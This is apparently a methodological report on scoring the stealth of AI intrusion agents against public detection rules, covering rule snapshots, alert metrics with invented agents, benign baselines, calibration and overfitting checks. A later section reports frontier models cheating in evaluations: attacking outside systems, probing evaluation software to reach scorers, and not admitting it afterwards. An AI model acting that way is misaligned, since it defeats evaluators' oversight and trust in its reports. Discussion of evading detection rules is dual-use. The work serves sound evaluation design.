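| Tested in 2026 | 8 | 11 |
| Tested in 2027 | 5 | 8 |

The newer agent triggers alerts on three fewer actions under either snapshot. The newer rules detect three more actions, which hid the difference. Repeated runs of one agent under one snapshot would show how much of the gap could be due to chance, and the stealth score's confidence interval should reflect that variation.

The laboratory should save the telemetry as early as it can: the original Windows log files, the Linux audit logs, the cloud provider's records and the complete network traffic. SOCBED can export its logs from Elastic's database, but the collector has already parsed them by then, so the export preserves any parsing mistakes. Cleaning the logs can also change the alerts, because a rule that checks a deleted or altered value can no longer match. Chakraborty and colleagues, for example, removed personal information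 and some infrastructure names before using their logs. A laboratory that publishes a cleaned copy should therefore keep the original and compare the alerts from both.

Rescoring can't match a 2028 rule to an event that nobody logged in 2026, so it helps to collect more data than today's rules require. The stored run also shows only what the agent did against the defences in place at the time. The agent might have acted differently if the original test had blocked it after an alert.

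### How quickly does a snapshot age?

*RuleAutoPilot* (2026) treats Emerging Threats Open as ground truth for writing Suricata signatures, partly because earlier evaluations used it as a baseline. But the rule set changes so often that its name alone does not identify a specific detector.

Long and Evans measured how much the rules in the log-based sets change by following 4,204 Sigma rules and 2,655 Splunk rules up to 10 April 2026. They counted only changes to the conditions that determine what a rule matches, excluding the edits to descriptions and formatting that make up most changes. About 56% of the rules in each set had changed at least once. Of those, the typical Sigma rule first changed after 60 days and the typical Splunk rule after 148. Even among rules at least three years old, 30% in Sigma and 32% in Splunk had changed more than two years after their creation.

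Newer versions of a rule are not consistently stricter or broader. Long and Evans estimate that between a quarter and a third of rules alternate between catching more attacks and raising fewer false alarms, although they relied on a language model to infer the purpose of each change. They also found that 9% of the changed Sigma rules and 25% of the changed Splunk rules had returned to the exact structure they had two versions earlier. Nearly half of Sigma's reversals came within a day, so a snapshot taken at an arbitrary moment could contain a mistake that the maintainers soon corrected. Choosing a numbered release reduces this risk, and the known-answer test should catch some of the remaining mistakes.

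*Ruling the Rules* (Vermeer, Van Eeten and Gañán, 2022) studied ET Pro, a paid set of network signatures that includes the free ET set. The Suricata version grew from about 39,500 to 43,900 rules over the two to three years studied, with occasional purges of old rules. About 68% of the rules never had a meaningful update while in use. In a random sample of 50 updates that did affect matching, all 50 reflected new information about threats, such as a changed malicious address. Most such updates should not change the alerts in a closed cyber range, where the builders invent the addresses.

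The best direct evidence comes from *A perspective–retrospective analysis of diversity in signature-based open-source network intrusion detection systems* (Asad, Adhikari and Gashi, 2023), which rescored attack traffic recorded in 2017 and 2018 with about 70 rule snapshots from 2017 to 2020, without changing the version of Suricata or Snort. With Emerging Threats rules, the share of malicious traffic that Suricata detected rose by less than 1% a year on the older recording and by at most 2.4% in a year on the newer one. The alerts themselves changed much more. On the older recording, only seven signatures raised the same number of alerts in all four years.

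Snort's detection rate was less stable. On the older recording, it rose by more than 19% between the 2019 and 2020 rules, mainly because of one new rule about incomplete connections, which also raised many false alarms. That rule alone could have made the same agent look much less stealthy under the 2020 rules than under the 2019 rules. Laboratories should therefore publish alert counts for each rule as well as totals.

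These studies suggest that a frozen snapshot remains useful for comparing agents for a year or more, but they don't show that it still represents what defenders run. In the SOC data that Teuwen and colleagues analysed for *Ruling the Unruly*, rules no more than a week old, which a frozen snapshot would have lacked, helped detect 7 of the 42 incidents. Another 10 were detected only by rules that hadn't been updated for over two years, so a laboratory that kept just the newest rules would miss more incidents than one that used a frozen snapshot.

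Reporting two scores makes sense, one from a frozen snapshot of the rules and one from the current rules. The frozen score should be the main one for comparing agents, because only the agent has changed. The current score shows whether the result still holds against rules that a defender could download today. With stored telemetry, producing this second score takes little more than computing time. A large gap between the scores is a reason to examine the rules responsible, and probably to choose a new frozen snapshot. The laboratory can then apply the new snapshot to all its old runs, so that old and new results remain comparable.

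### May a laboratory publish its snapshot?

All four public sets have licences that allow a laboratory to redistribute a snapshot, but the conditions differ.

| Rule set | Licence | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Sigma | Detection Rule License 1.1 | Keep the authors' names and the licence notice, and include the authors' names in alert messages |
| Elastic | Elastic License 2.0 | Include the licence, mark any changes, and do not offer the software to others as a hosted service |
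| Splunk | Apache License 2.0 | Include the licence and mark any changed files |
| Emerging Threats Open | Permissive BSD or MIT terms, with GPL version 2 for some old Snort rules | Keep the copyright and licence notices |

A laboratory can easily break Sigma's attribution condition by accident, because a converter may drop the author's name from the query it produces. Elastic's ban on hosted services should not affect a laboratory that publishes its own results, but one that plans to score other people's agents online should get legal advice. Laboratories may not freely share the paid ET Pro additions. Attack recordings and vendors' software have their own terms, so permission to publish the rules does not cover a whole cyber range or its logs.

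A laboratory that is allowed to publish its snapshot should do so, because a link may stop working. Uetz and colleagues found that their automatic daily builds sometimes failed when a download address changed, and they recommend keeping local copies of all the software.

### What a report must state

- **Rules:** the name of each set, its release or commit number and date, a checksum of the files, and the version of ATT&CK.
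- **Selection:** every rule that was switched on, the lowest severity counted, and all exclusions, including local ones.
- **Logging:** the operating systems, audit settings and Sysmon configuration, and any machine or service that sent no logs.
- **Parsing:** the collector, its version and the resulting field names.
- **Conversion:** the version of the Sigma converter, the field mapping and the finished queries.
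- **Schedule:** the SIEM's version, how often each rule ran, how far back it searched, and any limit on repeated alerts.
- **Network detection:** Suricata's version and configuration, the value of `HOME_NET`, the position of each sensor, signatures that failed to load and the share of packets dropped.
- **Resets:** what the laboratory restored or cleared between runs, in the SIEM as well as on the machines.
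- **Known-answer tests:** the recordings used, the alerts expected and received, and the rules that failed or remained untested.
- **Benign baseline:** the number and length of the harmless runs, and the alerts from each rule.
- **Results:** the alerts from each rule in each run, under both the frozen and the current snapshot.
- **Telemetry:** where the raw logs and traffic are, how long the laboratory will keep them, who may use them, and what it removed from any public copy.

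## How can alerts be turned into a stealth score?

A stealth score should combine, at a minimum, how far the agent got and what share of its attack steps raised an alert. An alert count alone is not enough, because an agent that fails in its first minute raises few alerts. Testers can also measure how often the agent reached its goal before any alert, how long the first alert took, and how far alerts exceeded the benign baseline. These measures can rank agents differently, so a laboratory should choose its main measure and settings before the test.

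### An invented example

Agents X, Y and Z in this section and all their results are invented. A laboratory runs Agent X ten times on a network of eight machines, for up to four hours each time, while simulated employees work on the same machines. The laboratory's detector consists of the Sigma and Emerging Threats Open rule sets. Neither blocks anything, so the agent can continue after an alert.

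The laboratory matches alerts to the agent's actions by machine, time and process. A "linked" alert is one matched to an action.

| | Reached the goal | Did not reach the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Linked alert (before the goal, if reached) | 4 runs | 2 runs |
| No linked alert | 2 runs | 2 runs |

Run 7, one of the runs with linked alerts, lasted the full four hours. The agent took 20 attack steps, of which 15 left telemetry that the rules read and 6 raised an alert. The detector stored 19 alerts during the run, including 7 linked alerts and 12 from ordinary activity.

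| Measure | Formula | Agent X | An agent scores well if it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of steps alerted | Steps with at least one linked alert / attack steps | 30% or 40% (run 7) | Takes steps that the rules miss |
| Share of runs finished before any alert | Runs that reached the goal before any linked alert / all valid runs | 20% | Succeeds without a single linked alert |
| Time to first alert | Time of first linked alert − start of attack | Median 2.5 hours | Avoids alerts early on, or works slowly |
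| Alerts above the baseline | All alerts − expected benign alerts | 3 (run 7) | Raises few alerts, however serious |

### Share of attack steps alerted

The two percentages for run 7 have different denominators. The detector flagged 6 steps, which is 30% of all 20 steps in the attack and 40% of the 15 with readable telemetry, the only ones the rules could check. The other five probably lacked readable telemetry because of the laboratory's logging rather than the agent's skill. But if the agent stopped a log, the steps it hid that way belong in both denominators.

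A laboratory should report both figures. The 30% figure will change if the laboratory improves its logging, even if the agent takes the same steps. The 40% figure can change too, because the new logs may record a step that no rule matches.

In *StealthCup*, Kern, Steffan and colleagues (2025) used a similar measure for human attackers. They ran a competition in which 12 teams, most of them from professional security companies, attacked copies of an office and industrial network and received penalty points for alerts. They then calculated what share of the steps in the teams' write-ups had raised at least one alert. A team could change this share by leaving steps out of its write-up. Tests of AI agents have a better denominator because the software that runs the agent records every command.

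The full record creates a different problem because extra steps can lower the alert rate. If Agent X had taken 20 more steps that no rule matched, its rate would have fallen from 30% to 15%, though a defender would have received the same alerts. The laboratory therefore needs to define how it groups commands into steps. For example, it could count consecutive commands as one step if they run on the same machine and serve the same purpose, and count a repeated action only once. It should also publish the number of steps that triggered alerts, since extra steps without alerts don't change that number.

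### Runs finished before any alert

Agent X reached its goal in six of ten runs, but a linked alert came first in four of them. It therefore reached its goal before any linked alert in two of the ten runs, or 20%. An agent that crashed at the start of every run would go undetected every time but score 0% on this measure, because it would never reach the goal.

*StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026) used a similar formula, the "safe success rate", for agents whose behaviour AI judges had rated. It also reported a "reckless solve rate", the share of runs that succeeded without stealth. For Agent X this would be 40%, and the two rates add up to its overall success rate of 60%. Rating only the successful runs can mislead, because the model with the best average stealth rating among its successes solved the task in only 47 of 115 runs.

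Dawson and Wood exclude runs that failed because of the test equipment, but they count a run as a failure if the agent ran out of steps. Stealth tests should do the same. Otherwise, a laboratory could improve an agent's score by labelling unsuccessful runs as invalid.

Ten runs give only a rough estimate. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for an uncertain proportion, is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

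Here p is the observed share, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96. Agent X had linked alerts in 6 of 10 runs, so p is 0.6 and the interval is about 31% to 83%. For the 2 of 10 runs that finished before any alert, the interval is about 6% to 51%. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) uses the more conservative Clopper–Pearson interval for some of its detection rates. For 6 of 10 runs, that interval would be about 26% to 88%.

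Narrowing the 31% to 83% range to about 10 percentage points on either side of the estimate would take roughly 90 runs. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy cost $168, so 90 runs at that price would cost about $15,000 for one agent.

Steps provide more data than runs, but applying the same formula to 6 of 20 steps would give too narrow an interval because steps in the same run depend on one another. A single noisy program, for example, can cause alerts on several steps. The laboratory should calculate the rate for each run and base the interval on how much those rates vary.

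This measure is also harsh on long attacks. Even if each step had only a 5% chance of raising an alert, independently of the others, an agent would complete all 32 steps of "The Last Ones" without one only about 19% of the time (0.95³²). Many agents could therefore end up at or near zero. Milestones along the way reveal more:

| Milestone | Runs that reached it | Runs that reached it before any linked alert |
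|---|---|---|
| Second machine | 8 | 5 |
| Control of the Windows domain | 7 | 3 |
| Goal | 6 | 2 |

Readers can use such a table to compare two agents at the same point in the attack, even if only one reaches the goal. Otherwise, the agent that goes further may look worse because it has had more chances to raise an alert. In StealthCup, the only team to complete both the office and the industrial objectives came last for stealth in the office part. Kern and colleagues say the team had concentrated on completing the attack.

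### Time to first alert

In the six runs of Agent X with linked alerts, the first linked alert came after 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 hours. Two other runs failed after 0.75 and 1.25 hours without a linked alert, and two reached the goal after 3.5 and 4 hours without one.

The average for the six alerted runs is 1.75 hours, but this leaves out the four runs in which the agent lasted to the end without an alert. Statisticians call such runs censored: the tester knows only that the first alert had not come by the time the run ended. The usual solution is the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients leave a trial before its end. At each first alert, it takes the runs that are still in progress without an alert and calculates what share of them continue without one. It then multiplies these shares together:

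- After 0.5 hours, 9 of 10 runs continue without an alert, so the estimate is 0.90.
- One run then fails, leaving eight. After 1 hour, 7 of 8 continue, and the estimate falls to 0.79.
- Another run fails, leaving six. After 1.5 hours, 5 of 6 continue, and the estimate falls to 0.66.
- After 2 hours, 4 of 5 continue, and the estimate falls to 0.53.
- After 2.5 hours, 3 of 4 continue, and the estimate falls to 0.39.

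The estimate first drops below half at 2.5 hours, so that is the median time to first alert.

The method assumes that a run that stopped would have had the same risk of an alert, if it had kept going, as the runs that continued. That may be wrong for an agent that gets stuck. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) found that AI attackers on a simulated military network ran out of workable routes and began repeating scans long before the session ended. Such an agent might raise more alerts the longer it runs. The laboratory should therefore publish how each run ended along with the median.

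The measured time to detection also depends on when the clock starts and stops. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studied four years of network alerts from the SOC of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research centre in Illinois. In November 2021, an attacker broke into one of the centre's database servers at 03:42. The break-in itself raised no alert, but the server began scanning machines outside the centre at 03:44, which raised the first one. An analyst recognised the attack and blocked the server at 07:11. A clock started at the break-in would show 2 minutes if it stopped at the first alert and about three and a half hours if it stopped at the response. But the same attacker had scanned the centre's network about a month earlier and raised five alerts, so a clock started at those scans would have recorded an alert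 weeks before the break-in.

In a cyber range, time to detection can be measured from the agent's first action against the network. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* ends the measurement at the moment of detection and includes any delay in delivering the logs. This shows how long a defender would have waited, but Splunk's hourly search could add up to 70 minutes that have nothing to do with the agent. The time of the logged event is a better end point for comparing agents.

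Even then, a slow agent has an advantage over a fast one that takes the same steps. The laboratory can also report the number of steps before the first alert and the time the agent needed to reach its goal. The maximum length of a run matters too, because a four-hour test would miss most of an attack that lasts more than a day. *SherAgent* (2026) examined 596 alerts from cloud services, company workstations and security clients and found that most of the attacks ended within four hours, but a few lasted more than a day and the longest up to a month.

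### Alerts above the benign baseline

Suppose the detector raises 0.5 benign alerts per machine per hour on Agent X's network. The expected number for one run is then:

8 machines × 4 hours × 0.5 = 16 alerts

Run 7 had 19 alerts, 3 more than the 16 expected. If benign alerts occur independently at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. The standard deviation here is 4, so an excess of 3 could easily be due to chance. About a quarter of runs with no attack would have 19 or more alerts, and a run would need at least 24 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

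Yet the laboratory linked 7 of these 19 alerts to the agent. The other 12 came from ordinary activity, a few fewer than average, which offset part of the attack's contribution to the total. The attack had raised alerts on six steps, but a tester who looked only at the total would have found no sign of it.

The steady-rate assumption is also optimistic. The supercomputing centre's network averaged 0.14 alerts per machine per four hours, so a Poisson model would give a standard deviation of about 0.37. Yang and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 12.65, about 34 times as much. Alerts come in bursts because a single misconfigured program or scan can set off hundreds. Testers should therefore measure the spread across repeated benign runs and use the Poisson figure only as a minimum.

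The expected number is also uncertain. If the laboratory had measured its baseline in a single four-hour run, the 16 alerts could easily have been 12 or 20. Averaging ten benign runs would reduce that error to about 1.3 alerts, again assuming a steady rate.

Linked alerts are the better basis for a score whenever the laboratory has a record of the agent's actions. They are also essential for the two measures that depend on the first alert, because benign alerts would otherwise distort the result. With four benign alerts an hour on the network, the first alert would come after about 15 minutes on average even if the agent triggered none. The excess is still useful for old recordings that lack a command log. It can also reveal indirect effects that linking misses, such as alerts from a service that the agent accidentally broke.

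### How to obtain a benign baseline

The laboratory should run the same network without an agent, using the same logging, rules, resets and simulated employees as the real test. Each benign run should last as long as an attack run and cover the same working hours. The laboratory should count the alerts from each rule on each machine, because a total can hide the fact that one rule produces most of them. It should repeat the benign runs after any change to the network or the rules.

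Many tests lack realistic ordinary activity. Landauer and colleagues' network was idle apart from the attack scripts, and Kern and colleagues simulated no real user activity in StealthCup. This probably helps explain why Suricata, using Emerging Threats and one other public rule set, had so few false positives in StealthCup. For the three teams they analysed in detail, 0%, 2.7% and 0% of Suricata's alerts were false positives. Kern and colleagues' abstract puts the false-positive rate of the open-source systems, including Suricata, above 90%, but their detailed results show such rates only for Wazuh, and only for two of the three teams.

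Simulated employees who browse the web and send emails are not enough either. Many alerts in real networks are benign triggers, meaning that a rule correctly matched something that turned out to have a legitimate explanation. Security staff interviewed by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, in *99% False Positives*, attributed most of their apparent false positives to them. At the supercomputing centre, Yang and colleagues identified about 7 million benign triggers in 20 months. The largest groups were:

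- 2.7 million alerts from security companies that the centre had asked to test its defences
- 2.6 million from failures in the logging system
- 1.4 million from outside partners' websites that the centre hosted on its own machines.

The centre's own security scans caused another 195,000. A realistic baseline should therefore include some administration, scheduled scanning and faulty equipment as well as office work. These activities resemble an intrusion more closely than browsing does, so they test whether the rules can distinguish the agent's activity from an administrator's.

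A baseline from one network does not transfer to another. Teuwen and Zambon studied two organisations that had the same SOC. The educational institution had roughly 560 Suricata alerts per internal address (over 28 million alerts for more than 50,000 addresses), while the IT company had roughly 100 (almost 500,000 alerts for just under 5,000 addresses).

Companies can spend longer on a baseline than most laboratories can. According to Prinos and Brush, Microsoft advises customers to watch a new EDR policy for 30 days before letting it block anything. They can then add exclusions for harmless programs. A laboratory may also add exclusions, but it should finish before the first agent runs, because later exclusions may remove the agent's alerts along with the benign ones.

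### Alert volumes in a real SOC

The supercomputing centre's SOC received an average of 134,738 network alerts a day from April 2018 to August 2020, and 24,965 a day from December 2020 to July 2022. The often-quoted range of 24,000 to 134,000 comes from these two averages, and single days varied much more. In the later period, the centre automatically blocked many suspicious addresses, which dealt with 45% of the alerts and left about 13,800 a day.

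| Cause, December 2020 to July 2022 | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempts | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Benign triggers | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

The 0.01% applies only to this later period and comes from three attacks. The break-in to the database server raised 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts, and 1,069 of those were a single type of alert, triggered by repeated attempts to log in to websites. The other two attacks raised 12 alerts and 1 alert. Without the database attack, the share would have been about one in a million. A score based on alert counts would rate the database intruder about a thousand times noisier than the attacker who raised one alert, mainly because of the repeated login attempts.

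These alerts came from Zeek, an open-source network monitor, and the centre's own rules, so they don't predict how many alerts Sigma or Emerging Threats Open would raise. The centre is also unusually open to outside researchers, which makes attacks harder to tell from normal use. But the study shows how much easier detection looks in a test than at a working centre. In run 7, the agent caused 7 of 19 alerts (37%). On the day of the attack that raised a single alert, the centre's analysts had 24,921 alerts in total.

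The analysts did find that attack through its alert. Network alerts exposed seven of the 11 successful attacks from 2018 to 2022, and users or other sources revealed the other four. A linked alert therefore shows that a defender had a chance to notice the agent, so a report should describe the run as "alerted" rather than "caught".

### How to combine rule sets

Laboratories that use several rule sets should count each step that raised an alert only once, because two sets may match the same event. In run 7, Sigma raised alerts on four steps and Emerging Threats Open on three. One step triggered both, so the union (the steps that at least one set caught) contains six steps rather than seven.

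| Rule set | Steps it could read | Steps alerted | Share of readable steps | Share of all 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigma | 13 | 4 | 31% | 20% |
| Emerging Threats Open | 6 | 3 | 50% | 15% |
| Union | 15 | 6 | 40% | 30% |

The separate rows are necessary because the union hides which rule set produced the detections. They also show again that the choice of denominator matters. Emerging Threats Open detected a larger share of the steps visible in its input data, but Sigma detected more of the attack overall.

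Adding a rule set can never reduce the union, and a laboratory that runs all four sets will usually report a higher share than one that runs two, even for the same attack. Readers should therefore compare unions only if they include the same sets. The extra sets also produce benign alerts, so the laboratory should publish the baseline for each set and for the combination.

Several detectors together can still miss many attack techniques. Kern and colleagues used seven configurations of four products, including commercial ones, and 11 of the 32 techniques raised no alert in any of them. Together, the configurations raised alerts for 66% of the techniques.

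### How a severity threshold can reverse a ranking

Suppose Agent Y attacks the same network as Agent X and also takes 20 steps. The laboratory compares Agent Y's run with run 7, first counting every alert and then only those rated high or critical.

| Alerts counted | Agent X: steps alerted | Agent Y: steps alerted | Stealthier agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All severities | 6 (30%) | 9 (45%) | X |
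| High and critical only | 4 (20%) | 1 (5%) | Y |

Agent Y raised many minor alerts, while Agent X raised fewer but more serious ones. Either agent could rank as stealthier, depending on the defender. An analyst who reads only serious alerts would be more likely to notice X. A SIEM that adds up minor alerts on each machine might flag Y first.

A laboratory should publish the result at every severity level and choose the level for its main score in advance. Rule sets can rate the same event very differently, so the laboratory also has to state how it translated severities between them.

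Kern and colleagues avoided a cut-off by giving each alert a weight that depended on its severity and the product that raised it:

penalty = sum of (weight × number of alerts)

For Suricata, the weights were 500, 30, 20 and 10 from critical to low, and for Wazuh they were 50, 3, 1 and 0.05. A low-severity Suricata alert carried the same penalty as 200 low-severity Wazuh alerts. The organisers chose this because Wazuh raises low-severity alerts for events as ordinary as a successful login. But the weights are a judgement, and another laboratory could reverse the ranking by choosing different ones. The penalty also grows each time the same rule matches again. This scoring works for a competition, which needs a winner, but a research report is more useful if it gives the steps and severities separately.

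Another option is to set a limit on false alarms instead of a severity level. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* ranks alerts by score and measures how many attacks a detector finds before it exceeds 10 false alarms a day. This makes different scales easier to compare, because the limit has the same meaning for every rule set. On Agent X's network, 0.5 benign alerts per machine per hour comes to 96 a day, so a limit of 10 would exclude most of the detector's minor alerts. However, the result depends heavily on the baseline, because the same limit would allow far more rules on a quiet cyber range than in a real office.

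### Calibration with a fixed scripted attacker

Two laboratories can check whether their detectors are equally sensitive by running the same scripted attack and comparing the alerts. The script follows the same steps regardless of their results, so any difference in alerts probably comes from the network, the logging or the rules. Running the attack also tests each laboratory's own logging, which a known-answer test on saved recordings cannot do.

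Suppose both laboratories run a calibration script of 20 steps before testing their agents:

| | Steps alerted, script | Steps alerted, agent |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory A, Agent X | 10 of 20 (50%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Laboratory B, Agent Z | 5 of 20 (25%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |

Agent Z seems stealthier than Agent X, but the script also raised alerts on only half as many steps at B, so gaps in B's detector may explain the difference. Doubling Z's result to 40% would correct for those gaps only if they affected Z as much as they affected the script. If B had failed to collect PowerShell logs and Z never used PowerShell, the gap would have made no difference to Z's result. B should find out which of the script's steps its detector missed, repair the logging and test the agent again. If the fault lies in the rules or field names, B can rescore the stored telemetry instead.

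In Uetz and colleagues' repeated runs on SOCBED, the number of detected steps changed with the logging but not from run to run, which suggests that such a script can be sensitive enough. Even a difference of one step between laboratories would therefore be worth investigating.

A suitable script should include steps for every log source and for the network sensor, plus a few ordinary-looking steps that should raise no alert. Laboratories can build one from existing collections such as Atomic Red Team, a public library of small scripted attacks. Such tools cannot adapt to a defender's response, which Balassone and colleagues consider a weakness, but this is an advantage for calibration. An autonomous attacker is less suitable because it may choose a different route on each network.

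Kern and colleagues made a similar check before StealthCup. They carried out the planned attacks by hand and confirmed that their customised Wazuh and Suricata rules detected all of them. Later, one technique raised no alert although the rules should have caught it, and they assumed the teams had found a way around the rules. Without the earlier check, a faulty sensor would have been an equally plausible explanation.

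The laboratory should run the script again after the last agent, because a detector can change during a test. Prinos and Brush found that Microsoft's commercial EDR behaved differently as their evaluation went on. In early trials, alerts left over from previous runs led it to stop the automated attacker almost immediately, so several consecutive runs produced nearly empty results. A script that suddenly failed to finish would have revealed the problem. The laboratory should therefore record how many of the script's steps succeed each time it runs.

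The script also gives readers a baseline for judging Agent X's alert rate. Agent X raised alerts on 30% of its steps, compared with 50% for the fixed script on the same network. The lower rate suggests stealth only if the two attacks involved similar kinds of steps.

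## Could an agent fit the public rules without becoming harder to detect?

Yes, an agent could in principle avoid the exact conditions in the public rules and still leave traces that other rules would match. Its stealth score would improve, but only against that one detector, which machine-learning researchers call overfitting.

In *You Cannot Escape Me*, Uetz, Herzog and colleagues (2023) judged that 129 of the 292 Sigma rules they analysed could be evaded. They count accidental misses as evasion, as well as deliberate ones, so a low alert rate on public rules does not by itself show that an agent has fitted them.

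An agent that had fitted the public rules would still threaten the many organisations that use them, but this would not mean it had become harder for everyone else to detect.

### Three routes to a better score

A model may have learned the rules during training, since anyone can download them. Language models can learn from such material. After Davaslioglu and Kompella trained Mistral, a small open model, on Sigma rules, its score for writing rules it had not trained on rose from 4.61 to 8.17 out of 10. The best model without this training, gpt-oss:20b, scored 7.88, perhaps because its original training data already contained Sigma rules. We can't tell from the score, because every prompt included field names, sample values and an outline of the condition, and gpt-oss:20b also graded the answers, including its own.

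When Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues asked ChatGPT for variants of 50 Sigma rules, 32 of its 93 answers repeated the original rule. The model could have copied the rule from the prompt, so these repeats don't show that it had memorized the rules.

A frontier model may have memorized the conditions of particular rules and may avoid them during an attack without being asked to, but this is still conjecture. A laboratory could test the memory part by giving the model the titles of rules published before and after its training cutoff, asking for their conditions, and comparing how many it gets right in each group.

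An agent could also look the rules up during the test. AISI has described internet access as standard in its cyber tests and common in other evaluations of frontier models, so many agents could have opened a public rule collection during an attack. Chakraborty and colleagues gave their agents a tool for searching Sigma rules, and in a published example run, the agent used it twice in its second step. But that agent was a defender instructed to write a rule. Whether an attacking agent would search for the defender's rules unprompted is still conjecture.

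Lookups are the easiest of these problems to check for because they leave a record. The laboratory can search the agent's commands and outgoing traffic for visits to rule collections, or block the agent's internet access. It should also keep copies of the rules off the network that the agent attacks.

Finally, developers could tune the agent against the scorer, either by running many versions and keeping the one with the fewest alerts or by using the score as a reward in training. Training on a security score is realistic, since Chakraborty and colleagues recommend their own benchmark's reward as a training signal for agents that write detection rules, but their proposal does not show that anyone has trained an intrusion agent this way.

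Tuning can be unintentional. If a developer tries 20 equally stealthy versions of an agent's instructions, and chance makes their alert rates vary with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the lowest rate will be about 9 points below their true rate on average. Running the chosen version again removes this error, so a published score should always come from new runs. New runs do not remove a real fit to the rules, which the laboratory needs different rules to detect.

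### Why the scorer must be out of reach

An agent might also lower its alert count by interfering with the scorer. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (21 July 2026) reports that every model tested for cheating attempted prohibited shortcuts, although AISI had not prompted any of them to cheat. AISI counted an action as cheating if it was outside the task's scope or against its rules, and was used to reach the goal in a way the task should not allow.

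The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the five models' rates of attempted cheating ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs). AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because its AI monitor may have missed some attempts.

The shortcuts included searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems outside the test and probing the evaluation software for the answer. A configuration error made one task impossible to solve. The model working on it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure, which set off a security alert.

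AISI's tasks required the model to find a hidden string and did not score stealth, so the claim that agents would also try to reach a stealth scorer is an inference. The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, gives it some support. The Decoder describes the attack as an attempt by OpenAI models to obtain a benchmark solution. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

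Asking the agent afterwards is not a reliable check. The models in AISI's study did not consistently admit their attempts, and described them as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was not much more reliable. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the prohibited action in 40% and Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning in 87% of cases.

A laboratory should therefore copy telemetry out of the range during the attack, through a connection that the agent cannot use to reach the receiving system. The rules, alerts and scores should be kept on separate machines, and the agent should receive no score during the run. Stealth testers should also review transcripts by hand before publishing results, as AISI does for capability results.

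The rules of the test need to distinguish the simulated defender from the laboratory. An agent that turns off logging on one of the range's servers is still attacking the defender, but one that tries to reach the scoring machine has gone outside the test. The laboratory should publish the number of runs in which this happens, because dropping them would hide a result that readers need.

### A detector for near-misses

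Uetz and colleagues responded to the weakness they had found by building AMIDES, a program that looks for events that resemble a rule without matching it. It runs alongside the ordinary rules and works as follows:

1. It extracts the search terms from each Sigma rule and treats them as examples of malicious activity.
2. It extracts terms from records of ordinary activity on the same network and treats them as harmless examples.
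3. It trains a classifier to separate the two groups, giving rare terms more weight.
4. When a new event resembles the rules more than it resembles the ordinary activity, AMIDES raises an alert.
5. A separate classifier for each rule then helps to rank the ten rules that the event most resembles, so that an analyst knows what to look for.

The researchers trained AMIDES on two weeks of program starts from a company network with more than 50,000 users. They tested it on the next two weeks, together with 512 events designed to evade the rules. At its default setting, AMIDES detected 358 of the 512 (70%) and raised no false alerts on 74.4 million harmless events. It ranked the evaded rule first for 63% of the evasions it detected and in the top ten for 95%.

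A lower threshold would have raised the detection rate to 75%, but on a network of that size, only about one alert in ten would then have been correct.

The researchers also trained a classifier on events that had triggered the rules, and it detected about 70% without false alerts, as did the one trained on real attacks. This matters to testers because they already have the rules but would have to create an attack for each one by hand.

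A stealth tester could run AMIDES over stored telemetry and compare the numbers of near-misses and alerts. If a new version of an agent produces fewer alerts but more near-misses, it is probably still doing much the same things in a slightly different form. The tester would then have reason to suspect that the agent had been fitted to the rules, but not proof, because near-misses also happen by accident.

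The 70% figure may not carry over to such a test. The same researchers wrote all 512 evasions, and an AI agent might evade the rules in other ways. AMIDES can't recognise an attack that resembles no existing rule, and attackers might learn to evade it too. AMIDES also needs harmless events from the network it monitors, which a newly built range does not have. Nearly all the evidence concerns Windows program starts. Uetz and colleagues tested only three evasions for each of three other kinds of event, and AMIDES detected all nine.

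### Held-out rules and the excess gap

A more direct check is to run held-out rules on the same telemetry. The held-out rules should cover the same behaviours as the public ones, because otherwise a difference in alerts may only reflect a difference in coverage.

A shared ATT&CK label is too loose a definition of "the same behaviour". MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) has proposed a more useful unit, the "implementation", which is a distinct way of carrying out a technique, defined by its path of execution and the parts of the system it has to use. An implementation is narrower than a technique but broader than one attacker's command. A laboratory can pair each public rule with a held-out rule that checks for a different trace of the same implementation.

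Suppose a laboratory tests an invented Agent W this way. It also runs a scripted control, the fixed attack that laboratories use for calibration.

| | Steps alerted, public rules | Steps alerted, held-out rules | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent W | 20% | 45% | 25 points |
| Scripted control | 50% | 55% | 5 points |

The script can't adapt to any rules, so its gap of 5 points suggests that the held-out rules are slightly more sensitive on this network. Subtracting it from the agent's gap gives the excess:

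excess gap = (45 − 20) − (55 − 50) = 20 points

This suggests that Agent W has fitted the public rules. The share of its steps that trigger alerts is 30 percentage points lower than the script's on the public rules, but only 10 points lower on the held-out rules. About two thirds of its apparent stealth advantage disappears when the rules change.

The laboratory also has to consider chance. If it ran Agent W ten times and the gap had a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error would be 15/√10, or about 4.7 points. The 95% interval for the agent's gap would be roughly 14 to 36 points. Assuming the script's gap stays at 5 points, the excess would be between 9 and 31 points. This interval reflects only variation between runs. A different selection of held-out rules might give another result, so the laboratory should also check whether a few rules account for most of the gap.

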